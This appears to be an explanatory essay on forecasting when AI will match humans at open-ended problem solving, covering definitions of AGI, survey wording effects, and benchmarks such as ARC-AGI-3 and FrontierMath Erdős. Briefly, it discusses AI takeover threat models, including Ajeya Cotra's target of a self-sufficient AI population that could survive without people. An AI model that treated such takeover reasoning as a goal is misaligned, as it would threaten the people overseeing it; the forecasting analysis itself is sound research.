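# When AI will match humans at open-ended problem solving, and how to set milestones that can be checked

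## What a forecast of human-level AI says

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when an artificial system will solve unfamiliar problems across many fields about as well as capable people do. This ability, human-level general problem solving, includes work on open-ended problems, which have no known answer or fixed method. Part of the work is deciding what to try and what would count as success. For example, finding out why a new battery design keeps failing is an open-ended problem, but calculating the battery's capacity from a formula is not. A system with this ability is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term has no agreed definition, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

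Published forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about how AI will develop, but much of it arises because people forecast different events or rely on different evidence.

### The four parts of a forecast

To judge a forecast of human-level AI, readers need an exact target event, a probability distribution over dates, the assumed conditions, and the evidence used. For example, the claim that an AI system will match strong human professionals at open-ended problem solving by the end of 2030 gives only a date and a rough description of the event.

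The target event is what has to happen for the forecast to come true. For the 2030 claim, the forecaster would have to say which professionals, in how many fields, at what cost, and whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or the system has to be on sale. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says one common error is using the same words to forecast very different things.

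Forecasters use the word "timeline" for a probability distribution that spreads 100% over the possible dates, with some share for "never". They often shorten it to a single year. The earliest known survey of the field shows what is lost without a distribution. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes this 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The percentages are shares of respondents, and apparently nobody asked how confident each one was, so we can't tell what chance any of them gave to arrival by 1992.

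Conditions are the assumptions behind a forecast, such as no major war or no deliberate slowdown in AI development, and they can change the forecast a good deal. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031 if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one, and think a slowdown 30% likely. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Both 50% and 41% correctly describe what this forecaster believes, so a reader who does not know whether a figure assumes no slowdown may see a disagreement where there is none.

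The last part of a forecast is the evidence for it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort the methods behind AI predictions into six types: causal models, extrapolation of trends, the "outside view" (comparison with a class of similar past cases), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. They trust models that break the problem into pieces more than they trust unaided judgement, because experts judge well mainly where they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get almost none. They also separate "grind", progress that hard work and resources will deliver, from "insight", progress that needs new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to date, and forecasters who expect AGI early disagree with those who expect it late partly about how much insight is still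 needed.

The same paper repeats an earlier result that rests on an error, that experts' dates look no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were an expert. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

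### Median, most likely year and early chance

The table below shows two made-up probability distributions for the same event. In a row that covers several years, each year has an equal share of the probability.

| Year of arrival | Forecaster A | A, running total | Forecaster B | B, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 11% | 21% | 4% | 5% |
| 2029 | 13% | 34% | 10% | 15% |
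| 2030 | 9% | 43% | 16% | 31% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 20% | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 85% | 8% | 98% |
| After 2045, or never | 15% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

The median is the date by which the running total of probability reaches 50%, which for A is the end of 2031. A's most likely single year (the mode) is 2029, but that year has only a 13% chance of being right. A's "10% chance by" date is the end of 2027. A could truthfully give a journalist any of these three years.

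Forecasts A and B have the same median, but their probabilities for 2027 differ by a factor of ten. A company deciding whether to have safeguards ready next year needs the 2027 probability in the first row, not the median. The probability that human-level AI arrives after 2045 or never also differs, at 15% in A and 2% in B.

Medians move as time passes, even without news. If 2027 ends and the event has not happened, A has to scale the remaining 90% of the probability up to 100%, keeping the later dates in the same proportions. A's median then moves a year later, to the end of 2032, while B's moves by less than a month. A's original median moves earlier, to the end of 2030, if A considers only the cases in which the event happens by 2045.

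Several newspapers confused the mode of a well-known forecast with its median. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, but 2027 was still his most likely year, so the scenario kept that date. When the group published a new model some months later, the newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the delay look a year longer. According to the group's correction, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

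In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution, closer to A than to B. He points to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Forecasters whose average moved that far were probably overconfident at the start. But a forecaster who has strong evidence for an early date and still uses a broad distribution will understate the chance that AGI arrives next year.

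### How current AI systems work

Most current forecasts start from large language models. These models are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), that take in text and give a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment in a very large body of text and code, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and many of the ways people reason in writing, because all of these improve prediction.

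Pretraining produces a system that continues text, which may not solve the user's problem, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Automatic checks use few resources and leave little room for dispute, which makes this training easier to apply to mathematics and programming. Open-ended problems often have no such check, or only a slow one. One of the main reasons forecasts give different dates is disagreement about how far skill at automatically checked problems carries over to open-ended ones.

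Both stages happen before the public uses the model. Developers can also use extra computation while the model answers, without changing its parameters. The model may write pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which a selection procedure picks the best. Each answer costs more and takes longer, but on hard problems it is often better.

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web search or a machine on which it can run code. The model writes an instruction, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours. An agent can run a crashing program, read the error message, change a line and try again, while a model without tools, given only a description of the crash, can do little more than guess at the cause. The harness includes the tools, memory,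 prompts and permitted number of attempts. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a result for "the best AI system" is hard to interpret without a description of the harness and the computation used.

Many such results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use them to compare systems and track progress. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts if it passes the tests attached to the problem. Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best systems all score so high that the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters who saw a best score of 72% on SWE-bench Verified expected it to saturate quickly and predicted about 90%. Scores ended nearer 80%. The Epoch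 AI analyst doubted that faulty questions caused the shortfall, but an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 makes that explanation more likely. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions.

### Early forecasts and what their failure shows

Researchers have made optimistic forecasts since the field began. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month, ten-man study in the summer of 1956. They thought that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" that summer in at least one of four areas: language, abstraction, problems then reserved for humans, and self-improvement. They also conjectured that creativity is competent thinking plus some randomness guided by intuition. Armstrong and colleagues find the plan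 careful and its confidence understandable, because the proposers had often reduced hard problems to simple models and had no reason yet to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder to program than advanced calculation. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, went further, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, as RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. No such machines existed by either deadline, 1980 or 1985. But in the original passage Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of problem solving, in work in rough surroundings and in face-to-face services, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI in the present sense.

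These failures are good evidence that able people close to the work can be badly wrong about it, especially when they generalise from early successes, but weaker evidence that today's early dates are wrong. Few people made the famous predictions. Of 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, five came from the first AI scientists before 1971. By the early 1960s, Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, seems to have expected slow progress. One of the most quoted predictions may be an invention, since Marvin Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Forecasters today also have years of test results, which Simon did not, although they can misread them. Experts have since underestimated progress too. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, reports that the progress of language models in 2022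 and 2023 surprised most of them. Large errors in both directions are a reason to forecast a wider range of dates, rather than to add twenty years to every date.

### The present spread

Forecasts of human-level AI are still far apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May that used a demanding definition of AGI. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster (a person selected for a record of accurate probability forecasts) put it at 2047. The two papers forecast different events under different conditions, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update*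 relies heavily on new estimates of how fast AI research is moving.

Comparing such forecasts first requires defining the target event and finding tests that measure creative, open-ended work. The next step is to examine the evidence on dates: measured trends, how much AI speeds up its own development, the arguments for a later date, and whether human-level problem solving needs senses and physical experiment. Surveys and individual predictions are easier to judge after that. The 2030 claim can then serve as a worked example. It needs milestones, which are earlier observable events whose occurrence or absence would change the forecast. It also needs written rules for settling each milestone and a way to score the result.

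## Choosing what to forecast: definitions of human-level problem solving

Forecasters define human-level AI in five main ways: by the work it could take over, by a set of tests it must pass, by how well it performs compared with skilled people, by how efficiently it learns, and by whether it could survive without people. A system can meet one definition and fall far short of another. Nobody wrote these definitions specifically for open-ended problem solving, so a forecaster who cares about that ability has to check how much each definition depends on it.

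### Work that AI could take over

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that economic value may miss abilities such as artistic creativity. The definition also seems to require deployment, so under it a law that kept a capable system off the market would delay AGI. Profit is an even worse guide. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone earns billions and is not generally intelligent.

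*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two definitions that the research group AI Impacts uses in its surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI is very demanding because it covers every task. A system that outperformed every scientist would not qualify if it could not wire a house as cheaply as an electrician.

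The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a narrower definition, which leaves out physical work. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same results instead describes the event as the year when a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard. The panel also forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, and they might take a year or two to agree about a system that already qualified.

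The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of stages. Its automated coder could do all the programming at a leading AI company without human programmers. Lifland and colleagues place the superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, although the post defining it also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The coder and the researcher are useful targets for anyone who thinks automated AI research will speed up everything else, but reaching them wouldn't directly show whether AI can solve open-ended problems in medicine or law. The researcher target is also hard to check. No company is likely to face that choice, because none would take AI away from its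 best researchers, so outsiders would have to infer which option a company would prefer.

### Batteries of tests

A forecaster can avoid arguing about "most work" by listing tests that one system has to pass. Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions that do this, with four tests each. The tests in the weak question, on "weakly general" AI, are a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), a set of common-sense reading problems, the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. The tests in the strong question are a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to catch the machine out, exam questions from many fields, programming problems, and the robotic assembly of a complicated model car. Hadshar, who reported on a forecasting tournament held in 2022, gives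 the Metaculus medians in October of that year as 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one.

Tests make a forecast easier to settle, but the Metaculus lists contain no open-ended problem. A system could pass all eight tests without having to decide which problem was worth solving. Morris and colleagues make a related point about five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They say it is unclear whether passing all five would show that a system is an AGI, though failing one may show that it isn't.

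Hendrycks and colleagues use a much longer list. They define an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and they take the abilities to test from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this model of human abilities from about a century of test results, by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to choose ten abilities, each of which counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

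| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and updating it | 2% | 4% |
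| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a correction later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas quickly, without false memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and calculating quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total hides differences among the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information could count as generally intelligent, yet under equal weighting a zero for memory storage lowers its total by only 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the use of a simple average. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that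 the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores.

Graders also have to make decisions that the theory does not settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists several, including how to adapt human tests to machines, what counts as memory, and whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. The paper deliberately leaves out movement, touch and specialist professional knowledge. The larger gap for open-ended problem solving is that producing ideas is only part of one ability and planning only part of another, so a system could score 100% without ever having worked on a problem with no known answer.

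### Levels, learning and independence

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with levels. They define each level by how well a system must perform on most of a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
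| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system can qualify by demonstration, without being deployed. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits many older definitions best. They do not say which tasks count or what share of them a system has to pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Until both are specified, two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the system's level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme has five grades of performance but treats generality as all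 or nothing. They propose grading the range of tasks as well.

All of these definitions measure what a system can do, however it came to be able to do it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this is a mistake, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" almost any level of skill. When a person plays chess well, we can assume that they are intelligent, because they had to learn the game with the same general ability that they use for everything else. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Very roughly, for each task in a stated range:

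efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Learning efficiency matters for open-ended problems because they are unfamiliar almost by definition, and the ARC tests are based on it. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, combines novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

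As a forecasting target, though, efficiency has no natural pass mark, and a system can score badly on it but still get good results. An example would be a system that cured a disease after learning from a million times more text than any scientist reads. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. A forecaster can still use Chollet's idea by limiting how much practice a system gets. For example, the target might require a system to reach a trainee's standard in an unfamiliar job with no more instruction than the trainee gets.

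Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the argument over "cognitive tasks" by forecasting a completely self-sufficient AI population instead. If every person died, the AI systems in this population, with their chips, power supply and robots, "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

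Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her target because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Her target depends on deployment as well as ability. If people were still running the power stations by hand, AI systems might fail the test even though they had the skill to run them. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate within a couple of years of being able to, so this makes little difference to her forecast. A forecaster who expects slow construction or strict regulation could reasonably give a much later date for self-sufficiency than for human-level problem solving.

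### How far wording moves the date

AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives the clearest measure of how much wording matters. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and it often gave random groups different versions of a question. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had 1,714 respondents, and the one about full automation of labor (FAOL) had 774. Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

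This 69-year gap makes little sense if respondents understood the definitions as written. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive by the time HLMI does, or shortly after. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

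Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions:

- The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not.
- Before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
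- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have imagined companies actually adopting the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

Fear of disruption can't explain much of the gap by itself. The HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which gives about 30% by 2037 on a straight line, while the FAOL forecast gave only 10% by 2037. It is hard to believe that AI researchers expected disruption to remove two-thirds of the probability within 14 years of the survey. The physical-work explanation also has little direct support. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to go, their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and science (77), and no manual trade was in the top five categories. The hard examples and the confusion with adoption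 are therefore likelier causes, but the survey cannot separate them because the two questions differed in all these ways at once.

The form of the question had a large effect even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years gave a combined 50% date 34 years away, while those asked for the years at which HLMI would reach certain probabilities gave one 17 years away.

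Superforecasters' answers also depend heavily on the target. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, their median date for one system passing four tests was 2060. The tests mixed items from the two Metaculus lists and left out the robotics task. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as deeply. They gave a 3.8% chance to a year in which world output would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The comparison is rough, since about 33 people gave dates for the four tests and 78 answered the later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy. Still, people who expected AI to pass the tests by 2060 did not expect it to replace all workers soon afterwards.

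### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that large language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and rejected requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfect reliability and mastery of every field. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into three ascending tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance (gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields), and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and Chen and his colleagues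 see no good reason to demand more of machines.

Some of the philosophers who were unconvinced replied in the comments to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table, a stored list of answers to every possible question, could give all the right replies without being intelligent. Will Conner argued that general intelligence plausibly requires the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and to learn from feedback, and that the authors dismissed both too quickly. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted during the argument. It begins with the tasks humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, the authors call that standard a bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

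Maudlin's objection matters less for forecasting than for philosophy, because a look-up table that solved every problem would be just as useful as a mind that did. But his wider point, that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, affects forecasts too. A student who wins an olympiad medal can probably learn to do many other difficult things, but a model that wins one after training on thousands of similar problems may not be able to, which is Chollet's point about chess. Conner's objection also applies to open-ended work, where choosing a goal is part of the problem.

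Others say AI already meets OpenAI's definition. The policy writer Dean Ball made roughly this claim about Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence because the model could not do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She attributed such failures partly to poor learning on the job and weak long-term memory. She also thought the argument was not very interesting, since nobody disputes that the systems are fairly general and fairly intelligent.

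She is right that much of the dispute is over what "AGI" means. If it means the broad competence of an ordinary person, allowing for odd gaps, then Chen and his co-authors have a reasonable case that it has arrived. But their evidence does not show that AI matches strong professionals at open-ended problems, because olympiad questions have known answers and the solver does not choose them.

### One model under four definitions

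The table below applies four of the definitions to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

| Definition | Does the model meet it? | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Not shown | Comparisons with 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, with costs |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Not known | A score: the paper stops at GPT-5. Graders would also have to decide whether saved notes count as long-term memory |
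| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Not known | An agreed list of tasks and a pass mark. The paper rated the models of 2023 as Emerging |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | No | None: people still build and repair the power stations, mines and chip factories |

Only Cotra's definition gives a clear answer. The others leave the question open, mainly because nobody has run the necessary tests or, in one case, designed them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels of Morris and colleagues, finds that existing tests do not cover the full range of human thinking and lack sound comparisons with people.

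### Rules for choosing a target

- Start from the decision that depends on the forecast. Someone worried about an AI takeover might choose self-sufficiency, while a company planning its hiring needs a target with occupations and costs in it.
- Name the people whom the system has to match. "Humans" could mean the average adult, a 90th-percentile professional or the best in the world, and those dates may be years apart.
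- List the fields in advance and set a pass mark for each. An average lets great strength in mathematics cover for a complete failure elsewhere.
- Besides the cost and whether a demonstration is enough, state how much human help the system may have.
- Try the target on a current system before forecasting it. If well-informed people disagree about whether the system already qualifies, the wording needs more work.
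- Forecast a second target that should arrive no later than the first, and check that its probability by each date is at least as high. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' two questions would have failed this check as a group.

Under these rules, the claim about 2030 needs a more exact target. One version is that by 31 December 2030, a single AI system will solve new open-ended problems at least as well as 90th-percentile professionals in eight of ten fields listed in advance. The system would have to work without human help and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and experts would judge the solutions without knowing which came from the system. Like most of the definitions above, this version covers only non-physical work, so a forecaster who thinks good problem solving needs physical experiments would have to widen it.

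## Testing for creative, open-ended problem solving

The target proposed for 2030 requires an AI system to solve new open-ended problems, so a forecaster needs tests that resemble them. Most benchmarks use problems whose answers are already known, and scores on them can rise fast without showing whether AI can solve new open-ended problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

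### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind*, first published in 1990, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new to everyone or only to the person who has it. She distinguishes three ways of reaching such an idea, and each would leave different evidence.

| Kind | What happens | Human example | What would show it in an AI system |
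|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | Someone joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | Comparing the atom to a solar system | A useful link between two fields that no earlier source had made |
| Exploring | Someone finds a new possibility within accepted rules | Proving a new theorem by established methods | A correct solution to a problem that people had tried and failed to solve |
| Transforming | Someone changes a rule, so that ideas that were impossible before become possible | Dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which led to new geometries | A new concept or method that experts go on to use on other problems |

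Experts can confirm a solution to an old problem within days or months. A transformation takes much longer to recognise, because other people have to adopt the new concept and get results from it. Combining is hard to test because language models are trained on so much text that an idea which looks new to the judges may come from an obscure paper. Testers can reduce this risk by using unsolved problems or ones they wrote after the model's training ended.

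Creativity is only part of open-ended work. Existing tests also differ in how much they let the AI system choose the problem and the standard of success.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments. Players get no instructions, so they have to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes the plans for the test, lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities the test requires. Humans can solve all the environments.

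The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting an environment, including actions spent on exploring it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the human baseline for each level at the "upper-median best human action count". The score for a level is then:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A system that needs fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115%. ARC Prize combines the level scores into a score for each environment, then averages the environment scores.

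| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. The original version had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37%. The later two figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The September score is for ARC Prize's standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features.

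These percentages are easy to misread because of the squaring. A system that finished every level with the same efficiency would score 0.5% if it took about 14 times as many actions as the baseline, and 62.7% if it took about 26% more. Real scores are averages that also include levels the system never finishes.

A high score is good evidence that a system can work out unfamiliar rules and a hidden goal from little experience, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. But it is weak evidence of creativity, because the designer of each environment has fixed the rules and the winning condition, and ordinary people find the solution. It is also hard to tell how much of the rise between March and September came from better general learning. ARC Prize does not publish its scoring environments, so they are difficult to memorise, but developers can still train a model on similar games.

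### Unsolved mathematics on a fixed budget

Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test of novelty because there is no solution for a model to remember. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left many hundreds of them, some trivial and some central to their fields. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that he thought were especially difficult and interesting, and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

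Each problem is a statement in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The model must submit a complete Lean proof that the statement is true or that it is false. It gets one attempt at each problem, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model has no internet access, but it has software for calculation and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in the benchmark.

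In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These attempts do not count towards the model's score, but they give some idea of how much its successes depended on luck.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
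|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and the other three less reliably and at greater cost. All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed, and the whole exercise cost over $220,000. Epoch AI concludes that AI breakthroughs in mathematics are "real but still fairly uncommon", at least on this budget.

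That was in September. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI lists outside solutions but does not count them towards a model's score, which covers only official attempts within the fixed budget.

The benchmark probably understates what models can do in ordinary mathematics, because translating a proof into Lean can take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of the Lean version was needed to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. In the benchmark, models decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and how. But a mathematician chose the problems, and the Lean statements define what counts as success.

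### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

AI companies have claimed bigger results using more resources. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The agents found a shrinking vortex that develops one. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D in the institute's formulation, and its solution includes a smooth external force acting on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean took another 17. Todd notes that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had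 not expected a result like this until about 2054. Formal acceptance of the proof could take several years.

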